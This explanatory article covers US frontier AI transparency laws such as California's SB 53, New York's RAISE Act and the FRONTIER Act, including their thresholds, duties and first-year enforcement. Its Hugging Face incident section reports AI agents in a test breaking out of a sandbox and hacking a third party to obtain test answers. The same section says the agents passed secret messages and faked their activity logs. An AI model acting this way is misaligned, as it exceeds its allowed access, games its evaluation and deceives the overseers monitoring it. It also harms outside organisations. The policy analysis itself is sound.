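# Transparency rules for frontier AI developers that cover the largest companies and exempt smaller ones

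## What are these transparency rules, and why do they cover only the largest developers?

Transparency rules for frontier AI developers require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents to a government agency, and to tell the truth about both. California, New York and Illinois have adopted such rules since September 2025, and a bill in the US House of Representatives would create a national version. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, a much broader law, contains related duties. Under the state laws and the House bill, only very large companies have the full set of duties. A smaller company that trains a model of the same scale has fewer duties, and a company whose models fall below that scale has none.

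### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many different applications. "Most capable" is hard to write into a statute, so legislators have used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

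That number measures training compute, the total number of additions, multiplications and similar operations that computers perform while training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a break, would need about 116 days to reach 10^26. California's count also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further rounds of training that a developer applies to a model it has already built.

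SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Information from the model does not count if anyone could find it elsewhere in much the same form. The definition also excludes biased hiring decisions and lost jobs, however widespread.

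A duty to disclose lets the developer decide whether to release a model, while a licence requires official permission first. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026 and comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A liability rule makes the developer pay for harm after it happens. A ban forbids the act itself. The bill that New York's legislature first passed included a ban on large developers deploying any model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of a mass-casualty or billion-dollar incident.

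Disclosure laws still have some force. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, which the state can enforce, and prohibits materially false statements about its compliance. But the developer writes the framework itself, and SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer can stay within the law by following a weak framework.

### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

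The American bills began with California's SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or national bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The compute threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. SB 1047 would have gone far beyond disclosure by creating new liability for "critical harms", requiring developers to build in a means of full shutdown, and making cloud providers monitor customers who train AI models.

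Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected, among other things, that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He announced the same day that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Those experts, Bommasani and colleagues, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. They took no position on any particular bill. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach built on published information, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and reporting of harmful events. They called thresholds for deciding whom to cover "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to choose them to suit the policy's goal and revise them as the technology changes.

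In the summer of 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which left the states free to act. Anthropic published its transparency proposal on 7 July. That same week Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, announced amendments to SB 53 that added new transparency requirements. Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law dropped the earlier bill's liability, shutdown and cloud-monitoring provisions. It kept the compute threshold but replaced the training-cost test with a revenue test, reserving the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

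New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law but ended up close to it. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the act on 19 December, a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, as reported in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment containing the final text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, as the amendment is numbered, repeats California's definitions of frontier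 model, catastrophic risk and large frontier developer almost word for word.

Illinois became the third state to adopt such rules when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but many of its substantive duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Dougherty (2026) reports in Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. They hope that rules in three large states will work as a national standard without action by Congress.

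On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four colleagues from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds tiers of duties by company size, including an annual audit for large developers. Its sponsors want a single national standard to replace differing state rules, an effect lawyers call preemption. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

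CSIS concludes from this history that the heaviest proposals failed and that the ones that became law mostly require what leading companies were already doing. SB 1047, SB 53 and the rewriting of the RAISE Act fit this pattern. Illinois fits it less well because its legislators kept a requirement for outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York had added such a requirement to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, then removed it before passage.

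### Anthropic's July 2025 proposal

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is one of the developers these rules are meant to cover, and it wrote its proposal for legislators at a time when SB 53 was still open to amendment. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) presents the plan as an interim step, something to have in place while industry, government and academics work out agreed safety standards and better ways of testing models. It has six tenets:

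1. Cover only the largest developers of the most capable models, as identified by some combination of computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, annual revenue and research and development (R&D) spending. Smaller developers should have "appropriate exemptions".
2. Require each covered developer to have a Secure Development Framework, Anthropic's name for a safety framework. It should explain how the developer will assess and reduce unreasonable risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and harms from models that act autonomously against their developers' intentions.
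3. Require the developer to post that framework on a public website, with redactions for sensitive information, and to certify that it is following it.
4. Require a system card, a public summary of a model's tests, their results and the safeguards adopted, when the developer releases the model. The developer should update the card if it substantially revises the model.
5. Make it illegal for a developer to lie about its compliance with its own framework. An employee who exposes such a lie would then be reporting a breach of law, and existing whistleblower protections would apply.
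6. Set minimum standards that start out light and flexible and can change as agreement on good practice develops.

Anthropic's two-page outline, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, gives some details of how such rules could work. Each developer's framework would name a corporate officer responsible for it, and the developer would keep copies for at least five years. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but the developer would first have 30 days to fix the problem. The outline does not require developers to report safety incidents, though all three state laws now do. It also includes no measures for securing model weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves. CSIS called that omission surprising because weights are a strategic asset that developers need to protect, and it found security measures in every other framework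 it compared.

Anthropic offered examples of where to draw the line, not a firm recommendation. It had internally discussed a cutoff of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in R&D or capital spending. It asked the startup community to comment on the thresholds and said they should be reviewed periodically. If passing either mark brings a developer in, the rule covers a heavily funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything. A threshold based on revenue alone, like California's, exempts that laboratory from the heavier duties.

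Anthropic said it exempted smaller developers to avoid burdening startups and "small developers with models at low risk" of threatening national security or causing catastrophic harm. This reasoning assumes both that paperwork a giant company can handle may be a heavy burden for a small one, and that small developers' models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The exemption needs both assumptions, because the burden of compliance would be a weaker reason to exempt small developers if their models were dangerous. Yet the outline exempts startups based on revenue or spending alone, so it relies on size as a guide to danger.

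California's legislators gave similar reasons in the opening findings of SB 53, citing the need to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

Anthropic acknowledged that the proposal would not have required much of the company, comparing the Secure Development Framework to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to similar documents at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It argued that a law would prevent companies from withdrawing disclosures they had been making voluntarily. The law would also give policymakers evidence on whether stronger rules are needed.

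Within a year, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework* that transparency alone is "not sufficient" for advanced AI. It called for independent evaluation and a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but it still proposed to apply these duties only to very large developers.

### Three camps

Supporters of a narrow rule want disclosure duties for the largest developers and few or none for everyone else. They include Anthropic and the organisations behind SB 53, which a California Legislature analysis lists as Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make the same case in Congress. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in a statement from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight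 of Advanced AI* (2026), that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and not startups. Supporters agree more on which companies to cover than on what to require. Some would require only publication, while the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's later framework add outside scrutiny.

Others hold that even limited rules harm startups and slow innovation. Industry associations have been the main proponents of this view in state legislatures. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The committee cautioned that some groups might not yet have revised their positions after late changes to the bill. The Trump administration is a powerful ally, but its objections are broader. It criticized "red tape and onerous regulation" in general in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and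 its legislative recommendations of March 2026 include a light federal framework that would displace state laws. SB 53 places no duties on ordinary startups, so the argument that it harms them has to rest on indirect costs or on the prospect that a startup will one day grow large enough to be covered.

Critics of the exemption think that rules covering only the largest developers miss real dangers. Newsom made the best-known version of this argument in 2024, when he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that other critics of the bill expected more efficient training methods to produce worrying capabilities below a fixed compute threshold. These critics do not all want the same remedy. The argument can support wider coverage, a test based on what a model can do, or a veto, which was Newsom's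 choice.

The camps also overlap. Newsom later signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as the bill he had rejected. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. The California Legislature made a similar concession in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed.

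## What must a covered developer publish and report, and what has that produced?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before the New York and Illinois laws, so it is the only state law with a record of how these duties work in practice. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text. The act places some duties on anyone who trains a frontier model (a "frontier developer") and others only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue ("large frontier developers").

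| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly |
| Transparency report at release | Basic facts about the model | Summaries of risk assessments, results and outside involvement |
| Risk from internal use | No duty | Send summaries to the state, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days; within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Nothing further |
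| False statements | None about catastrophic risk or its management | None about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation; notice of rights | Anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Duties of every frontier developer

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer's report must give the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The act does not require a smaller developer to publish anything about danger. A system card that contains the same facts satisfies the requirement.

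Deploying a model triggers the duty to publish a report on it. The act defines deployment as letting a third party use, alter or copy a model, or build it into other software. Giving outsiders a model mainly for testing does not count, and neither does using it inside the company. A developer can therefore use its most capable model internally for months before it must publish a report on it.

Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. A critical safety incident is any of four events:

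1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

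Under this definition, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody has yet been harmed. The developer must report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

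The act also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. This ban is wider than the reporting duties because it can cover blog posts and interviews as well as official documents. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

### The large developer's framework

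A large frontier developer must write a safety framework covering ten subjects, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, the response to incidents, internal governance, and the adoption of national, international and industry standards. The developer must also explain when it will update the framework and how it manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

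In each case, the act requires a developer to describe its approach. The developer must explain how it uses third parties to assess risk, but the act does not require it to hire any. It also chooses its own thresholds.

The developer can also rewrite the document. The act requires a review at least once a year, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic published its own framework under the act, it argued that the law prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. That is accurate, but a company can still weaken a commitment if it publishes the change and explains why.

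When a large developer releases a model, its transparency report must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to satisfy its framework. For models it uses internally, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are not made public and, like incident reports, are exempt from California's public records law.

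### Redactions, whistleblowers and penalties

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act does not give any official a routine right to read it.

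SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees". A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop these employees from disclosing information, or retaliate against them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but not to journalists. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, seek a quick injunction and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting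 channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter.

SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported for the San Francisco Public Press that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The act's text partly supports this complaint. It does not extend the new protection to a software engineer or salesperson who happens to find evidence of danger, and it does not mention contractors. But it leaves California's general whistleblower law in place and expressly preserves other employees' right to report violations of SB 53 under that law. "Illusion" therefore overstates the gap, which affects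 employees outside the safety teams who see a serious danger that breaks no rule. That could plausibly happen because the act sets no maximum level of risk.

Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer by definition has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the act but faces no fine under it.

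### Where other rules differ

New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Large developers must register with the state. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. The FRONTIER Act would make yearly audits a federal requirement. California's legislators removed audits from SB 53 that would have started in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also removed the Attorney General's power to make rules. The final act replaced it with recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

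In the European Union, the AI Act creates the legal duties, and a code of practice offers companies one way to meet them. The code's safety and security chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most capable ones. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), signatories of the code supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, while California's SB 53 requires companies to publish theirs. The European regulator can measure a framework against set criteria, but the public may see less of it. The code's deadline for reporting an incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Fines for providers of these models are much larger under the AI Act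 than under SB 53, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Frameworks in the first year

Most leading companies had safety frameworks before any state required one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. The earliest policy dated from September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one.

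Developers expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, also judged that these frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority over decisions. SB 53 does not strictly require any of these, so a framework without them can still be lawful.

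It is harder to show how much the public learned. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework explains how the company assesses and reduces risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said much of the framework evolved from practices it had followed for years. The company kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that may go further than the law requires. The separation could matter in court because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the act. A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may not bind the company in the same way, although a misleading statement about it could still be unlawful.

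### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune (*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*) that the framework called for special safeguards on models in this category, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

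OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came together with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged having no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relying on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement.

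The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the organisations behind SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

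The allegation remains unproven. It depends on what OpenAI's framework meant and whether the model had long-range autonomy. A court could settle the framework's meaning from public documents, but the model's autonomy is a technical question, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Good faith might excuse a misleading statement about compliance, but the act provides no such defence for failing to follow the framework. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a safety report to compare with it.

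Enforcement also takes staff, and Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building an AI accountability programme that month, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was then investigating xAI over sexual images its chatbot had generated of people without their consent, which fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

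### The Hugging Face incident

A more serious test came on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing the offensive cyber skills of two models, one of them unreleased, with its usual safety filters off and the models confined to a computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

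*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, also describes an outside investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research. The investigators reported that around 1,200 agents found a message board where they left one another secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

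Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that OpenAI did not have to report the hack to the state because it "did not meet the threshold". Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, from bodily injury to a catastrophe, and the hack had hurt nobody. Only the clause on deception could apply, and Arnold and Llerena examined it condition by condition while the facts were still emerging. They thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to finish the task. They considered it arguable that the test was not "designed to elicit" deception, since OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking skill. The hardest condition to satisfy was that the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

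The investigators' report appeared in late August, after Snow had spoken, and it strengthens the case on deception, because agents that fake their activity logs are hiding what they do from the people monitoring them. It is still unclear whether the incident met the condition about catastrophic risk, and it would have been just as unclear to OpenAI's lawyers in the 15 days after the company discovered the attack. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must know what an incident means before it has to report it, although the purpose of reporting is to help the government find that out.

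Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the earlier hijacking of a German website. Mission Local reported that none of these events triggered SB 53. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Bonta announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack.

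The public's information came largely on OpenAI's terms. The company chose to admit the investigators, limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and had them agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. Official incident statistics are not yet available, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. The Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports is due the same day.

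### What California can verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the act as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold most of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. Some of the study's writers worked on the 2025 California report that proposed this approach, and two have since joined the Office of Emergency Services and Anthropic.

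SB 53 gives state officials information about developers but few ways to verify it. They can check whether a required document exists and compare a transparency report with the framework it is supposed to follow. They also receive confidential summaries, incident reports and tips from employees, and the Attorney General can sue. But the act requires no outside audit, and it gives no agency the power to test a model or inspect the data behind a developer's risk assessment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first year has largely fit that prediction, since a watchdog raised the Codex allegation and the victim of the summer's hack was the first to make it public.

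The act lets state officials share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but it has no equivalent provision for the summaries on internal use. Arnold and Llerena find such limits puzzling because assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information about national security, and the federal government is better placed than the state to act on that information.

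Singer and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They leave several choices to the state, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive.

California has begun building a supply of outside assessors. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state certify organisations to assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Assessment under SB 813 is voluntary, though a court may consider it if someone later sues the company over harm. The criteria for certifying assessors are due in May 2027,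 and the auditors' register opens in 2029.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Some critics objected to SB 53's approach from the start. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the act sets a low floor because it only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and communicate honestly about it, and the company may change the plan when necessary. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the bill by quoting Newsom's own remark that it "does a little, not enough". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the act's weakness to lobbying by the technology industry.

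By mid-2026 two of the companies the act covers were also asking for more than it requires. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied its June framework, explained that the company no longer thought transparency was sufficient because AI was advancing so quickly. A few years earlier AI models could barely write code, and in 2026 one of Anthropic's models found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

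Anthropic proposes keeping the requirements for a safety framework, a system card and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three. The report would cover internal models if they are substantially riskier than the released ones. Developers would estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and publish enough of their reasoning for a reader to reach roughly the same conclusion as someone with full access. Each year they would certify to a government agency that they had followed their frameworks.

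A covered developer would have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company within six months of such a law's enactment. The evaluator would see unredacted reports, use the developer's most capable models, ask questions and publish its own review, including any disagreement about the level of risk and any redaction it considered unjustified. Anthropic worries that companies would seek out lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It acknowledges that there is no mature market of evaluators yet.

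Developers would also have to protect their weights, training systems and internal processes against outsiders and insiders, and test those defences regularly. Contractors as well as employees could raise concerns without retaliation. Fines would grow with repeated violations and worldwide revenue, so they would matter to a large company in a way that SB 53's penalties may not. A government agency could also seek to stop a developer from releasing further models if, for example, the developer had skipped the independent evaluation or the evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. In extreme cases, the agency could seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers several versions of this power, including one that requires the agency to go to court each time.

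Anthropic's proposed definition of a critical safety incident drops California's requirement of injury for the theft of model weights but keeps it for loss of control. It also keeps the deception clause nearly word for word. The Hugging Face attack, a month after the proposal, would therefore have raised the same doubts under Anthropic's definition as under SB 53, though the proposal's six-monthly report and outside evaluator would have offered other ways for it to come to light.

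OpenAI made a narrower request that closely fits the incident. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for behavior that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it.

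The state government then went further on some points than either company had requested. In September, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), citing apparent attempts to use AI products to create biological weapons and cases of AI agents defeating companies' security. The recommendations that followed in November, set out in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), call for state baseline standards for all AI companies and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These remain recommendations, and most would need new legislation.

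Defenders of disclosure accept that it is only a first step, but argue that it has to come before other rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law eases this dilemma by producing evidence while the technology develops. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

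Events in 2026 support the general argument better than they support SB 53 as written. Information about failures did influence policy quickly, as Newsom issued his executive order less than two months after OpenAI's admission. But the most important information did not come through the act. A more secretive company might have given lawmakers far less to work with, and Arnold and Llerena note that a voluntary system rewards secrecy because companies that volunteer details attract more scrutiny than those that do not. They propose that developers report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or that expose a failure of safety or security, even if no one has been hurt. To keep the burden low, a developer could send a brief notice at once and a full account after dealing with the emergency.

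## How do the laws decide who is covered?

Legislators use thresholds to decide which developers a disclosure rule for frontier AI covers. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity, such as the computation used to train a model, with a fixed value, such as 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. California's SB 53 has two thresholds, one based on compute for frontier developers and one based on revenue for large frontier developers. Other regimes use different quantities or values, or combine them differently, so the same company can have heavy duties under one regime and none under another.

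### What a threshold can measure

Bommasani and colleagues start with the rule's purpose when choosing a measure of who is covered. Legislators who want to spare startups can use head count or revenue. Those who want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability can use test results for that ability, and those who fear large-scale disruption can use the number of people who rely on a model. The choice then depends on how early a developer can know the quantity, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The six measures that legislators and companies have used or proposed differ on all of these points.

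| Measure | When a developer knows it | Main difficulty in measuring it | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Which work to count | Data-centre operators |
| Training cost | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | Prices vary between developers and over time | Auditors |
| Revenue | At the end of the accounting period | Very little | Auditors, or anyone if the company publishes accounts |
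| AI R&D spending | Roughly from the budget, exactly at the end of the period | What counts as AI research | Auditors |
| Tested capability | After training | Few agreed tests | Testers with access to the model |
| Number of users | After release | Counting users of copies that other people run | Depends on how people get the model |

Developers can tell in advance whether a model will exceed a training compute threshold, because they have to plan their computing needs before a large training run. Test results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release, which is too late to trigger duties about how a company trains its models. However, compute is an imperfect guide to capability.

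Companies that operate data centres could in principle help outsiders verify a compute figure, though SB 53 does not set up any such check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a similar check might work, though its purpose is to verify that companies have shifted computing power away from making models more capable. Each company would log its computing jobs, with the type of chip and the processor-hours used, and publish a summary for an outside auditor to verify. Dean and Larsen think that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to deceive. An auditor could also use the logs to check whether a training run had crossed a compute threshold, after converting processor-hours into operations.

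Training cost is easier to picture than 10^26 operations but harder to compare between companies. One developer may own its chips while another rents them, so the same training run can cost them different amounts. Falling chip prices would also take models out of coverage without making them less capable. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test alongside its compute threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's SB 1047 also had both, but neither bill's cost test is in current law.

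Revenue is the simplest of the six to apply because companies already track it. But a company's sales indicate little about its AI. Bommasani and colleagues warn against company-wide measures that ignore the peculiarities of the AI industry, because these can miss a small company with a powerful model, such as China's DeepSeek, and cover a very large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. By head count, even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might have looked small when the California report appeared in 2025.

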